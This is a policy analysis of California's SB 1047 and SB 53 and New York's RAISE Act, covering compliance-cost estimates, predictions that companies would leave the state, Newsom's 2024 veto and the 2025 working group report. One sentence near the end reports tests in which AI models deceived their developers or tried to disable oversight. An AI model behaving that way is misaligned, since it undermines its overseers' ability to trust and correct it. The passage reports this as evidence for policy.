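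Overlapping laws reduce the marginal cost further, because a company that has already written a safety framework for Europe can reuse much of it in California. In August 2025, Gounardes and Bores (2025), in *Europe’s New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary*, pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of other developers had agreed to follow the European Union's code of practice for AI. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Signing the code shows that these companies considered its rules workable, but not how much they spend on following them.

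### Estimates in staff hours

New York's RAISE Act is the best available comparison for SB 53. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026), the two laws cover the same models and use the same $500 million revenue threshold, apart from a few extra conditions in New York. Wiley's law firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026 and it takes effect in January 2027. The available estimate of compliance costs, however, is for an earlier version that, like SB 1047, required outside audits and banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models.

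Rinehart (2025) produced the estimate in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets. He had leading language models estimate from the bill's text how many hours a frontier AI company would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the first-year work would take about half to one and a half employees.

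One of the answers appears to be *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, which Anthropic's chatbot Claude generated. It breaks down the hours by duty.

| Duty | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Safety protocol | 400–600 | 80–120 |
| Record keeping | 200–300 | 100–150 |
| Publishing documents and sending them to the state | 150–200 | 60–80 |
| Outside audit | 300–400 | 200–280 |
| Incident reporting | 100–150 | 50–80 |
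| Whistleblower protection | 200–250 | 60–80 |
| Legal and compliance work | 400–500 | 200–250 |
| Duties before training, if they apply | 150–200 | 50–75 |
| **Actual sum** | **1,900–2,600** | **800–1,115** |
| **Total that Claude gave** | **2,100–2,800** | **1,200–1,600** |

Claude's first-year total is 200 hours too high, and its total for later years is 400 to 485 hours too high. The top of Rinehart's range for later years, 1,600 hours, is the same as Claude's total, so the published estimate probably includes the error.

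SB 53 requires no audits and no separate work before training. Without those two items, the first-year total is 1,450 to 2,000 hours. This is only a rough guide to SB 53, because the bill has other requirements, such as regular summaries of the risks from models that a company uses internally.

The individual figures are also guesses. Claude did not survey companies or examine their records, and it gave no source for figures such as the 60 to 80 hours for coordinating senior managers. Rinehart saw the wide range of answers as a sign that the law's costs were unpredictable, but it could equally mean that chatbots are unreliable at estimating them.

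Rinehart had tried the method on other rules a few months earlier. For *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025), he told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and compared their answers with official estimates. One of the rules was a proposed federal requirement that developers of advanced AI models report to the Commerce Department every quarter. The department expected compliance to take at most 15 companies a total of 5,000 hours a year, or 333 hours each if there were 15. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours in the first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140.

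Rinehart concluded that the chatbots consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did, but ChatGPT's figure for this rule was lower than the official one. More importantly, nobody knew how many hours companies would need, so the comparison could not show whether the chatbots or the officials were closer. Official estimates are also unreliable. Rinehart cited a 2018 federal review that found one paperwork estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

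The department's figure also depends on the number of companies. If only five shared the 5,000 hours, each would need 1,000. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association objected that 5,000 hours was far too low, but Rinehart reported no alternative figure from them. He did find a dollar estimate from the head of a cryptocurrency payments company, who thought a business might pay $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Her company was not a frontier AI developer, and Rinehart did not explain how she reached those numbers.

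### Comparing the hours with training costs

Rinehart did not convert his estimate of RAISE Act compliance hours into dollars, but his earlier article gives several hourly rates. The table applies those rates to his first-year range.

| Hourly rate | 1,070 hours | 2,810 hours | Higher cost as a share of $100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $56.40, a mix of office staff, compliance officers and lawyers | $60,000 | $158,000 | 0.16% |
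| $100.61, lawyers | $108,000 | $283,000 | 0.28% |
| $395, software engineers on contract | $423,000 | $1.1 million | 1.1% |

The highest rate, about $800,000 a year for full-time work, is the most realistic for a frontier AI company, where experts are expensive. Even at that rate, the paperwork would cost about 1 percent of the $100 million minimum for training a new model covered by SB 1047. Cottier and colleagues projected that the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, and the paperwork would cost about 0.1 percent of a $1 billion run.

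This conclusion holds even if the chatbots' estimates are much too low. If the true number of hours were ten times their highest estimate, the cost would be $11 million, or 1.1 percent of a $1 billion training run. For a developer that spent only $100 million, it would be 11 percent. The claim that paperwork alone would ruin the largest developers is therefore very hard to believe.

However, paperwork may be the smallest part of the cost. Claude's list includes the staff hours needed to write test procedures, record results and work with an auditor. It leaves out the staff hours and computing power needed to run safety tests, the auditor's fee, fines, lost secrets and delays.

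Testing could easily cost more than the documents. As an illustration, suppose that 20 researchers who each cost $500,000 a year spend three months testing a model. Their time costs:

20 × $500,000 × ¼ = $2.5 million.

This is more than twice the highest paperwork cost in the table. But the law adds only the cost of tests that the developer would not have run anyway. If the developer had already planned four fifths of the work, the law would add $500,000.

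A long delay could cost far more than either. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and is useful for 12 months before a better one replaces it. If the replacement arrives on schedule, each month of delay wastes about $83 million of the training cost. SB 53 should cause little delay, because developers can publish the required report on the day they release the model. SB 1047 could have caused more, because a developer that found an unreasonable risk would have had to fix the problem or cancel the release. Its opponents did not estimate how often that would happen or how long the fixes would take.

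The cost of a delay also depends on competitors. Bores described a company that spends six months on safety testing and loses customers to a rival that spends three. A law that made both companies test for six months would remove the rival's advantage, so the careful company would lose less. Customers would still wait longer for the rival's model.

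## Claims that AI companies would leave California

OpenAI told Wiener in August 2024 that SB 1047 would lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California. Members of Congress, trade groups and venture investors made similar predictions that summer but did not estimate how many companies or people would leave. Neither SB 1047 nor SB 53 exempts a developer that leaves the state, so an established company would have saved little by relocating. The bills could more plausibly have influenced where founders start new companies, but that effect is much harder to detect.

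### What opponents predicted

Representative Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat from San Jose, wrote to Wiener on August 7, 2024, that she saw "a real risk" that companies would "incorporate in other jurisdictions or simply not release models in California" (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

A developer could incorporate outside California or withhold a model from the state without moving any jobs. Many companies with headquarters in California are already incorporated in Delaware. Withholding a model would hurt the developer's customers in California, but its staff could stay. Lofgren's one example was Meta, which had decided not to release some advanced models in Europe because of European rules. This is good evidence that a large developer will keep a product out of a market, but little evidence about whether one would relocate.

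Eight California members of Congress, including Lofgren, wrote to Newsom about AI legislation on August 15, according to the House Science Committee Democrats. OpenAI (2024) cited both letters in its own letter to Wiener, dated August 21, and said that SB 1047 would slow innovation and "lead California's world-class engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state". Fortune reported this as a claim that companies would leave. OpenAI was more cautious about companies, agreeing with Lofgren only that there was a real risk they would leave, and did not say that it planned to leave itself. It offered no evidence beyond her warning.

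OpenAI wanted the federal government, rather than California, to regulate frontier models. A federal law with the same duties would have cost developers about as much, but it would have given them no reason to prefer Texas to California. The claim that companies would leave therefore depends on how much they could save by operating outside California, which may be much less than the full cost of the law.

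After the bill passed, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024) asked Newsom for a veto on behalf of a coalition that included the National Venture Capital Association. In a letter dated September 6, the coalition predicted that people would see the bill as "creating a hostile environment for innovation" and that investment would move to other technology centers in the United States and abroad. It also warned that customers might abandon American cloud providers because the bill required operators of large computing clusters to collect information about their customers.

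The coalition estimated a loss of future tax revenue "in the realm of tens of millions of dollars" but did not show a calculation. Encina estimated that each worker pays about $16,700 a year in state income tax. At that rate, $20 million to $90 million is the tax from about 1,200 to 5,400 workers, or roughly 1 to 5 percent of the workers Encina counted. The coalition's figure also included revenue from other industries that use AI, so it implies that even fewer workers would leave AI companies. A loss of that size would matter to the state budget, but it is hard to reconcile with the coalition's warning, in the same letter, of a "potentially devastating" effect on the whole AI industry.

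### When moving would pay

The departure claims assume that a company compares the cost of staying with the cost of leaving. It gains from a move if:

yearly cost the move avoids × years of savings > one-time cost of moving + value of what it loses by being elsewhere.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 employees in California and would spend $50,000 to relocate each one. The move would cost $50 million. If it saved the company $5 million a year in compliance costs, the company would need ten years to recover the money, even if no employees quit to avoid moving. The highest estimate of paperwork costs under New York's early RAISE bill was about $1.1 million for the first year, so $5 million is a high assumption unless the law also causes expensive tests or delays.

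If a law makes California less attractive, founders and job seekers can respond long before an established company does. A founder with two employees can move at almost no cost, and an engineer choosing between job offers in San Francisco and Austin may not need to move at all. But a startup that has not trained a frontier model has no duties under SB 53, so it would save nothing in compliance costs by starting elsewhere.

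### Whom the bills cover after a move

In *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, his August 11 reply to Lofgren, Wiener (2024) wrote that the bill's duties applied to companies doing business in California, wherever they were located. A company that developed its models elsewhere could escape those duties only by giving up all its business in the state, which he called the fifth largest economy in the world. According to The Digital Insider's *OpenAI warns California’s AI bill threatens US innovation*, he made the same point about OpenAI's letter and called the fear of an exodus "nonsensical".

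Wiener was right that moving would not end a company's duties, but the bill did not contain the condition he described. The final text from the California Legislature defined a developer only by the model it trained or fine-tuned, and did not require it to be in California or do business there. The duties for operators of computing clusters had no such requirement either, so moving a data center to Nevada would not have ended them. One type of harm in the bill was linked to the state, because "critical infrastructure" meant systems whose failure would seriously affect California, but that link depended on where the damage occurred, not where the developer was.

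SB 53 also has no condition about where a developer is located. The $500 million threshold for a large developer counts worldwide revenue, so a company cannot fall below it by moving its headquarters or selling less in California.

Read literally, both bills cover even companies with no connection to California, but a state can enforce its laws only against companies that have enough contact with it. In *California's New Regulations for Developers of Frontier AI Models* (2025), the law firm Baker Botts expects California to apply SB 53 to companies that sell AI products there, as it does with other laws. This is close to the rule Wiener described.

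Leaving the market would be expensive. Suppose that a developer has $1 billion in revenue and earns 10 percent of it in California. If 20 cents of each dollar remain after the cost of serving those customers, withdrawing would cost the company:

$1 billion × 10% × 20% = $20 million a year.

Under SB 53, a developer would have to expect 20 violations a year, each with the maximum $1 million fine, before the fines alone made leaving California worthwhile. Under SB 1047, one violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have brought a $100 million fine if it caused harm or an imminent threat. A developer that expected a 20 percent chance of such a violation each year would have broken even by leaving. Damages could have made leaving more attractive, but a developer that left could still face a lawsuit if someone used its model to attack a Californian power grid.

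### Whether California can regulate companies in other states

A company might hope a court would stop California from applying either law so widely. The US Constitution gives Congress power over trade between states, and courts infer from this that state laws may not burden such trade too heavily, a limit known as the dormant Commerce Clause.

In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the US Supreme Court rejected a challenge to Proposition 12, a California law that bans the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces. Pork producers had objected that the law imposed large costs on farms in other states. A law review article, *The Relevance of Ross to Geolocation and the Dormant Commerce Clause*, argues that the Court's analysis also matters for state regulation of the internet. But a court could uphold Proposition 12 and still object to SB 53, because Proposition 12 applied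 to pork sold in California, while SB 53 applies to anyone who trains a large enough model.

New York's RAISE Act is more specific, covering only models that someone develops, deploys or operates at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* suggests that this limit might give the New York law a better chance in a Commerce Clause case.

Moving might not help companies even if a court challenge to SB 53 succeeded. If a court struck down the law entirely, companies that stayed in California would be free of it too. If the court limited the law to companies doing business in the state, which is how Wiener said SB 1047 would apply, companies that moved but still did business there would remain covered. Moving would help only if the court held that California could not regulate a company that developed its models elsewhere but sold them in the state. A developer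 that relocated in the hope of such a ruling would be taking a considerable risk.

Andreessen Horowitz, which had opposed SB 1047, published *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI* (Perault and Ramaswamy, 2025) in September 2025. The paper objected that many state AI bills, including proposals in California and New York, "impose costs well beyond their borders". If so, a company cannot avoid those costs by leaving California, which makes a mass departure less likely. The objection may still be a good reason to prefer a federal law.

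### How laws in other states reduce the gain

When opponents made their claims about SB 1047, no other state had a law on frontier AI safety, so a developer could have avoided such duties by leaving California's market and kept the rest of its American business. That is no longer possible because, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting for frontier AI. Illinois governor JB Pritzker signed his state's law on July 6, 2026, and Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, reported that it was modeled on similar legislation in California and New York. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as part of the same emerging consensus.

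A developer that moved from California to New York would find some of the rules stricter.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Registration | None | Large developers file a statement about their ownership and offices |
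| Fees for running the program | None | Large developers share the cost |
| Whistleblower protections | Yes | No |

On November 17, 2026, New York's attorney general announced an AI unit to enforce the state's RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Once the act takes effect in January 2027, a developer in Texas will also have to comply if it offers its models to New Yorkers.

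Because the state laws overlap, a developer would save less by escaping any one of them. Suppose a developer spends $1 million a year to comply with the first state's law and $200,000 a year for each additional one, because it can reuse most of its documents. Complying in California, New York and Illinois would cost it $1.4 million a year. If it somehow escaped California's law, it would save only $200,000 a year, since it would still need the documents for the other two states.

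Opponents can fairly reply that California started this trend. If SB 53 encouraged other states to pass similar laws, the claim that companies would leave California became weaker because they would face similar costs elsewhere. That reduces California's own loss, but it would do little to reassure someone who thinks the laws are harmful.

### Why a new company might still start elsewhere

A law can discourage founders even if it doesn't apply to them. National Law Review's *California’s SB 53 and Emerging AI Regulation* (2025) advised startups that SB 53 probably did not apply to them directly but could still affect them commercially and through their reputation. For example, a large customer might expect a startup that supplies it to follow similar safety practices. Moving to another state would not remove this pressure if the startup kept selling to the same customers.

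Founders may also worry about future California laws. The legislature wrote in SB 53 that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and that more legislation might then be necessary. A founder who expects to train large models could reasonably read this as a warning of stricter rules, but they would be a reason to avoid California only if they depended on a company's location more than SB 53 does.

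Some enforcement depends on location. State officials can more easily investigate a company whose offices, records and executives are nearby. SB 53's whistleblower protections are part of California's Labor Code, so a developer whose staff all worked in Texas could argue that the protections did not apply. Whistleblower protection may be the only substantial duty a company could shed by moving its staff. The saving would be small for most companies. By Claude's estimate for the early RAISE bill, whistleblower protection would cost less than $100,000 in the first year, even at Rinehart's highest hourly rate.

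A law's reputation could matter more than any of these savings, because founders act on what they believe about it. Bold Decision told voters in a poll that SB 1047 might cost small startups tens of millions of dollars in fines. A founder who believed this might have chosen another state, although the bill would have covered very few startups. California would then have lost a company because of a mistaken belief, and the opponents who spread it would share the blame with the legislators who wrote the bill.

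A bad reputation would still have to outweigh California's advantages for companies to leave. The Bay Area attracted more than half of the world's AI startup funding in 2023, so a founder who goes elsewhere may find it harder to meet investors or hire experienced researchers. That could easily cost the company more than filing a few reports with the state.

### What evidence would support the claims

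An announced move is the most direct evidence that a law drives companies away, but companies move for many reasons, including taxes, rents and housing prices. An executive who dislikes a law may blame it for a decision the company would have made anyway. The announcement is more convincing if the company explains which legal requirement it expects to avoid and then moves its staff.

Reports of companies' plans are weaker evidence. The Digital Insider, citing unnamed sources, reported in 2024 that OpenAI had paused an expansion of its San Francisco offices because of uncertainty about regulation. OpenAI did not mention the pause in its letter to Wiener. Even if the report was accurate, a company fighting a bill has a reason to let legislators hear about such a pause. Office leases and job postings from the following year would be better evidence.

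The location of new companies would be more useful for testing the rejoinder about founders, because a company that never starts in California does not announce its departure. A researcher could compare the change in California's share of new AI companies with the change in its share of other technology startups, which the bills did not affect. Suppose that California's share of new American AI companies fell from 50 to 46 percent after a law passed, while its share of other technology startups fell from 40 to 38 percent. The estimated effect of the law would be:

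(46 − 50) − (38 − 40) = −2 percentage points.

The other half of the fall probably had causes that affected all technology companies, such as high rents. The method works only if the two shares would have changed equally without the law, which is a strong assumption for an industry growing as fast as AI. It also works better for SB 53 than for SB 1047, because SB 1047 never took effect and the data could show only how people reacted to the prospect of it.

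Hiring data can reveal a gradual shift, such as a San Francisco company that keeps its headquarters but adds most of its new researchers in Seattle. Investment data are available sooner but can mislead, because a few very large deals make up much of the total. Encina's figures imply a world total of about $52 billion in 2023, so one additional $5 billion deal in another region would have lowered the Bay Area's share from 52.6 to 48 percent even if no company had left.

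Wiener told Lofgren that people had also predicted departures over California's privacy law, that such predictions had "consistently proven false", and that California was still the world's center of technological innovation. He did not cite a study, and the comparison is imperfect because a rule on handling personal data affects companies differently from a ban on releasing dangerous models. California's continued lead makes it unlikely that the privacy law caused a mass departure, but it does not rule out a smaller loss, because an industry can grow quickly even if a law drives some companies away.

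## The reasoning of the 2024 veto message

In his message vetoing SB 1047, Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by size instead of danger, and that its approach lacked evidence. He gave no estimate of what the bill would have cost the state, AI companies or the California economy. In his public remarks before the veto, he had talked more about the risk to California's lead in AI.

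### What Newsom said before the veto

At an AI summit in Berkeley in May 2024, Newsom warned that over-regulation could put California in "a perilous position", according to CalChamber's *2025 Business Issues* (2025). KQED's *How California Lawmakers' AI Bills Could Set a New Code of Conduct* reported that he equivocated when asked about SB 1047 that month.

Newsom was more specific on September 17, when the bill was on his desk. At a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he said he was concerned about a "chilling effect" on AI development. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). He thought signing the wrong bills over several years could profoundly harm the state's competitiveness, a concern more about the combined effect of many laws than about SB 1047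 alone. Understanding AI's *Governor Newsom vetoed California's most controversial AI safety bill* (2024) quotes him as particularly worried about open-source developers.

Newsom sounded uncertain when he spoke to the Los Angeles Times for *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024). He said he had just watched two leaders in the field argue backstage for and against signing, and that the decision on a bill like this depended on how persuasive the last caller had been.

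### The argument step by step

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, dated September 29, argued as follows:

1. California has a large stake in AI. It is home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and it leads because of its universities, its workforce and its intellectual freedom.
2. SB 1047 selects models by the cost and amount of computing that went into them. The main question in the debate is whether the law should look at a system's actual risks instead.
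3. Smaller, specialized models may turn out to be as dangerous as the largest ones, or more so. A law that ignores them could give the public "a false sense of security" and might also hold back useful innovation.
4. The bill takes no account of whether people use a system in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. It applies strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system.
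5. Regulation should rest on "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", meaning a study of what AI can do and how its abilities are developing.
6. California must still act before a major catastrophe, and may have to act alone if Congress does nothing.

The economic part of this argument consists only of the first step, the remark about innovation in the third, and a closing phrase about not "unnecessarily thwarting the promise" of AI. Newsom did not mention jobs, tax revenue or companies leaving. His explanation of California's lead weakens the economic case against the bill, because the bill would not have taken away the state's universities or workforce. His objections about scope and evidence would apply even if compliance cost nothing.

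The veto message also left out much of what business groups had told Newsom. CalChamber's *Request for Veto* (2024) objected to liability "regardless of culpability", to the rules on identifying cloud customers, and to the shutdown requirement, but Newsom raised none of these objections in the message. He also rejected the view OpenAI had put to Wiener that frontier AI was a matter for the federal government. This was not his usual position on federal rules. A day earlier he had vetoed another Wiener bill, on speed warnings in new cars, because it would have created a "patchwork" alongside federal standards.

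### State costs and the other vetoes of 2024

Newsom noted that SB 1047 would establish the Board of Frontier Models but did not say what the board would cost. He did not mention CalCompute.

Newsom did object to state costs in many other vetoes that season. The California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024) reprints his messages on 66 Senate bills. Twenty of them contain the same paragraph, in which he praises that year's balanced budget and urges discipline about costly bills outside it. In several more, he cites costs in different words. The California State Assembly's *Assembly Journal* (2024) has the same paragraph in messages on Assembly bills. CalMatters found that Newsom gave budget concerns as a reason for about 40 percent of his 183 vetoes. It listed SB 1047 among the bills whose goals he wanted to pursue differently.

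The sums in those vetoes were often no larger than the estimates for SB 1047. Newsom rejected a plan for climate-resilient schools because it would cost "multiple millions of dollars", roughly what his own Government Operations Agency had expected the Frontier Model Division and the board to cost ($5 million to $10 million a year). He also used the standard paragraph in vetoing an AI bill, SB 892, which would have set rules for the state's purchases of automated decision systems. He vetoed a bill on free condoms in public schools, objecting that it created cost pressures in the millions, even though, like CalCompute, it would have taken effect only if the legislature funded it.

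Newsom could therefore have made a budget objection to SB 1047 in words he was using every few days. He did not, which is fairly good evidence that administrative cost was not a main reason for the veto. But a governor need not list every reason, and no official had estimated the cost of the final text.

### Where the count of 32 companies came from

Newsom's count of 32 out of 50 matches the one in the Chamber-linked Encina study. Encina Advisors took that number from the *Forbes* AI 50 list of April 2024. Newsom gave no source, but his figure very probably comes from the same list.

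The match does not show that the study influenced Newsom, because the number was widely used. The bill's own sponsors, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, cited "32 of the Forbes top 50 AI companies" in their statement criticizing the veto, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). Six months later, the California Governor's Office put the figure in a headline in *ICYMI* (2025), and it has since raised the figure to 33 (California Governor's Office, 2026).

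"The world's 50 leading AI companies" loosely describes the list, which excludes Google, Meta and Microsoft because their shares trade publicly. According to Data Phoenix's *Forbes released its sixth annual AI 50*, *Forbes* considered only privately owned companies and chose from about 1,900 submissions using an algorithm and panels of judges. The count is also a poor measure of whom SB 1047 would have burdened, because few of the 50 companies were likely to train a covered model.

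### Whether the argument holds together

Wiener complained that Newsom had faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough, in a statement from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Both criticisms can be true, since a size threshold can miss a small dangerous model and catch a large harmless one. The difficulty is that fixing the first error costs money. Take an invented case in which 10 models are above the threshold, 2 of them dangerous, and 100 are below it, 1 of them dangerous. If each assessment costs $1 million:

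- Assessing only the large models costs $10 million and finds 2 of the 3 dangerous ones.
- Assessing all 110 costs $110 million and finds all 3.

Finding the third dangerous model costs an extra $100 million. A governor worried about a chilling effect on AI development would be unlikely to welcome that expense. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, similarly doubted in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom would have signed a version with a lower threshold. A gap in coverage is normally a reason to extend a law or add another one. It justifies a veto only if the law would make people careless about the models it missed, and Newsom offered no evidence that it would.

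Mowshowitz also argued that danger depends on what a model can do, whatever its intended use. People can quickly adapt a capable general model to almost any purpose, and nobody can recall its weights after publication, so the developer has the best chance of preventing harm. This argument supports regulating models, but not necessarily by size. Developers keep getting the same performance from less computing power, so Newsom's warning about smaller models is plausible, although he gave no example.

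The gap that Newsom criticized resulted partly from making the bill cheaper for industry. An early version had also covered cheap models that performed about as well as the largest ones, but legislators had removed that rule by June 2024.

Newsom's claim about "basic functions" is partly right. A developer whose large model turned out to be harmless would have had to do much the same work as one whose model was dangerous. But the bill's duties applied to a model as a whole, so a developer would not have had to test each function separately, and a business that used the model to summarize emails would have had no duties. Mowshowitz understated the developer's duties when he wrote that it was "in the clear" after release, because yearly audits and incident reports would have continued.

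Wiener called any suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped write it. Expert support doesn't show that a rule works, but Newsom did not say what evidence would have satisfied him. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection later read this part of the message as a response to a familiar dilemma, in which early rules may prove unnecessary but waiting may mean failing to prevent the harm. Newsom wanted to study the problem first and still act before a catastrophe, which is possible only if the study is quick. He also had no data to support his claim that the bill might curtail innovation.

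Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after the veto, saying that it protected communities while letting the AI industry thrive (California Governor's Office, 2025). SB 53 also relies on a computing threshold, so he evidently accepted selecting models by size when the duties were lighter. This suggests that the burden of SB 1047 mattered more to the veto than he implied in the message.

Some critics thought industry pressure was the real reason for the veto. The Los Angeles Times reported that Facebook and Google had together spent nearly $800,000 in six months on lobbying over SB 1047 and dozens of other policies, and that technology executives had given generously to Newsom's campaigns. In KQED's *California Blinks* (2024), Wiener said the governor's office had not engaged with his office while the bill was moving through the legislature. Thad Kousser, a political scientist, suggested instead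 to KQED that officials who could not predict the bill's effects may have heard many warnings from industry and chosen the safer course. Lobbying records are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

### What share prices can show

The veto came on a Sunday, and Mowshowitz found no major movement in the shares of large AI companies when trading opened on Monday. He concluded that SB 1047 could not have substantially affected the industry, because anything that slowed AI progress would have hurt the chipmaker Nvidia.

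The size of the expected movement depends on how likely investors thought the bill was to become law:

expected rise after a veto ≈ probability of signing × loss in value if signed.

If investors saw a 20 percent chance of signing and expected the law to reduce Nvidia's value by 5 percent, the veto should have raised the price by about 1 percent. If they expected a loss of 0.1 percent, the rise would have been 0.02 percent, too small to distinguish from ordinary trading. The veto was also not a great surprise, according to MultiState's *California's Newsom Signs 18 AI Bills But Vetoes SB 1047*, and Mowshowitz acknowledged that worries about the supply of quartz for chips may have affected prices that day. The flat market is modest evidence against a disaster for the largest companies, but it is not evidence about startups, whose shares are not publicly traded.

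### Whether regulating by use would cost less

The journalist Timothy B. Lee defended Newsom's distinction in Understanding AI. He asked readers to imagine a 1984 proposal to make chipmakers test every new chip for safety because someone might put one in a bomb. Whether a chip is dangerous depends on the device around it, and Lee thought the same was true of AI models. The comparison works well for a hiring tool or a self-driving car but less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed, because a model that can explain how to make a biological weapon supplies the dangerous information itself.

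Lee conceded that his approach, rules for finished systems, could easily be stricter and more burdensome. Dean Ball, the critic who had helped to write the September poll, called the veto wise in Hyperdimensional's *What Comes After SB 1047?* but was alarmed by what might replace the bill. He warned that rules for "high stakes" uses tend to spread, since officials count even casinos and ballparks as critical infrastructure. He noted that companies seeking state contracts in California already had to document all their uses of generative AI. Mowshowitz expected small companies and academics, whom SB 1047 exempted, to suffer most.

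Both men were predicting where Newsom's reasoning would lead, as the veto message does not set out a system of rules by use. Whether such a system costs more depends on how many organizations it covers:

total cost = number of organizations × cost for each.

If five developers each spent $10 million, the total would be $50 million. A rule that cost each user of AI only $5,000 would reach the same total at 10,000 users, and a rule for all employers or medical offices could easily cover more than that. A rule limited to AI that controls power stations might cover a few dozen companies and cost far less. Regulating by use is therefore cheaper only if legislators keep the list of uses short. It also does little to stop criminals, who will ignore a ban on misuse.

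Some of the AI bills that Newsom signed that month impose small duties on many more organizations than the few that SB 1047 would have covered. One requires certain health care providers to tell patients when AI has written a message about their care. Another requires developers to publish information about their training data, and Mowshowitz reads it as applying to anyone who offers a new AI system to Californians.

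### What Newsom announced the same day

The veto came with a set of other measures, which the California Governor's Office described in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024). Newsom had asked three experts to help the state develop "workable guardrails" based on the kind of empirical analysis he found missing from SB 1047:

- Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed the bill
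- Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace
- Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing and data science at UC Berkeley.

He also signed SB 896, which requires the Office of Emergency Services to analyze threats that generative AI poses to critical infrastructure. The office was already working with frontier AI companies to study the energy sector, and Newsom directed it to assess water systems the following year and communications soon after. His administration would consult unions and businesses about AI in the workplace. The announcement said he had signed 17 AI bills in 30 days, but it listed 18. It gave no cost for the expert group or the new risk assessments.

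## The 2025 working group report and how it shaped SB 53

The experts Newsom consulted after vetoing SB 1047 published their final report in June 2025. They gave no figures for what regulating frontier AI would cost or how much damage it would prevent. They argued that California knew too little about the most powerful models and that making developers disclose more would cost little. By July 8, three weeks later, Wiener had turned SB 53 from a short bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute into one based largely on the experts' recommendations. In September the legislature narrowed the bill to answer business groups' objections, dropping a requirement for outside audits that the experts' reasoning had supported.

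### The group and its method

Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, the three experts Newsom named on the day of the veto, led the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) presented the group's conclusions. All the contributors were affiliated with Stanford, UC Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace.

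The group published a draft on March 18, 2025, and received more than 60 comments, with at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. The Office of Governor Gavin Newsom (2025) called this "robust public participation". The group published the final version on June 17. It took no position on any bill and did not cover AI's effects on jobs or the environmental effects of data centers.

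Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for lacking an empirical basis, so the group had to decide what counts as evidence about a technology whose worst harms have not happened. It thought the science of testing AI was too immature for anything like the randomized trials that policymakers can often rely on in medicine, and it accepted a wider range of evidence: published research on what models can do, simulations and safety tests, and the history of other technologies. As an example, it said that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to know it would do enormous damage.

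The historical part consists of three longer case studies and three short ones.

| Case | What happened | Lesson the group drew |
|---|---|---|
| Internet security | Engineers designed the first networks for a small, trusted community. In 1988 a student's program spread to 5–10 percent of connected machines within a day | Build in safety early, because first designs are hard to change |
| Tobacco | Companies confirmed the harm of smoking in private and cast doubt on it in public. A 1998 settlement cost them an estimated $200–240 billion over 25 years | Make companies disclose what they know about risks |
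| Fossil fuels | ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63–83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections uncertain | Have outsiders check companies' claims |
| Pesticides | Regulators fine violators but also support safer methods and allow emergency exemptions | Combine penalties with help |
| Building codes | Builders follow very detailed rules and still put up homes every day | Set clear standards |
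| Seat belts | The United States required them in new cars in 1968. They have saved about 8,900 lives a year | A safety rule need not make a product less useful |

These cases are better evidence for acting early than for the claim that acting early costs little. In the first three, the danger was real and the response came too late, while in the other three, regulation worked. None involves a government that regulated a new technology early and later found that the rules were unnecessary or had held back something valuable, so the cases can't be used to estimate how often that happens. The group acknowledged other limits, including that a state can control pesticides or buildings within its borders much more easily than software. It also stressed that it was not accusing AI companies of having the tobacco companies' motives.

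The more recent technical evidence came largely from AI developers. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. Bommasani and colleagues also cited tests in which models deceived their developers or tried to disable oversight, though they thought none of these cases probably showed an immediate risk. This evidence is stronger than anything Newsom cited in his veto message, but most of it describes laboratory tests rather than harm to the public. The state also relied heavily on developers to report the dangers of their own products.

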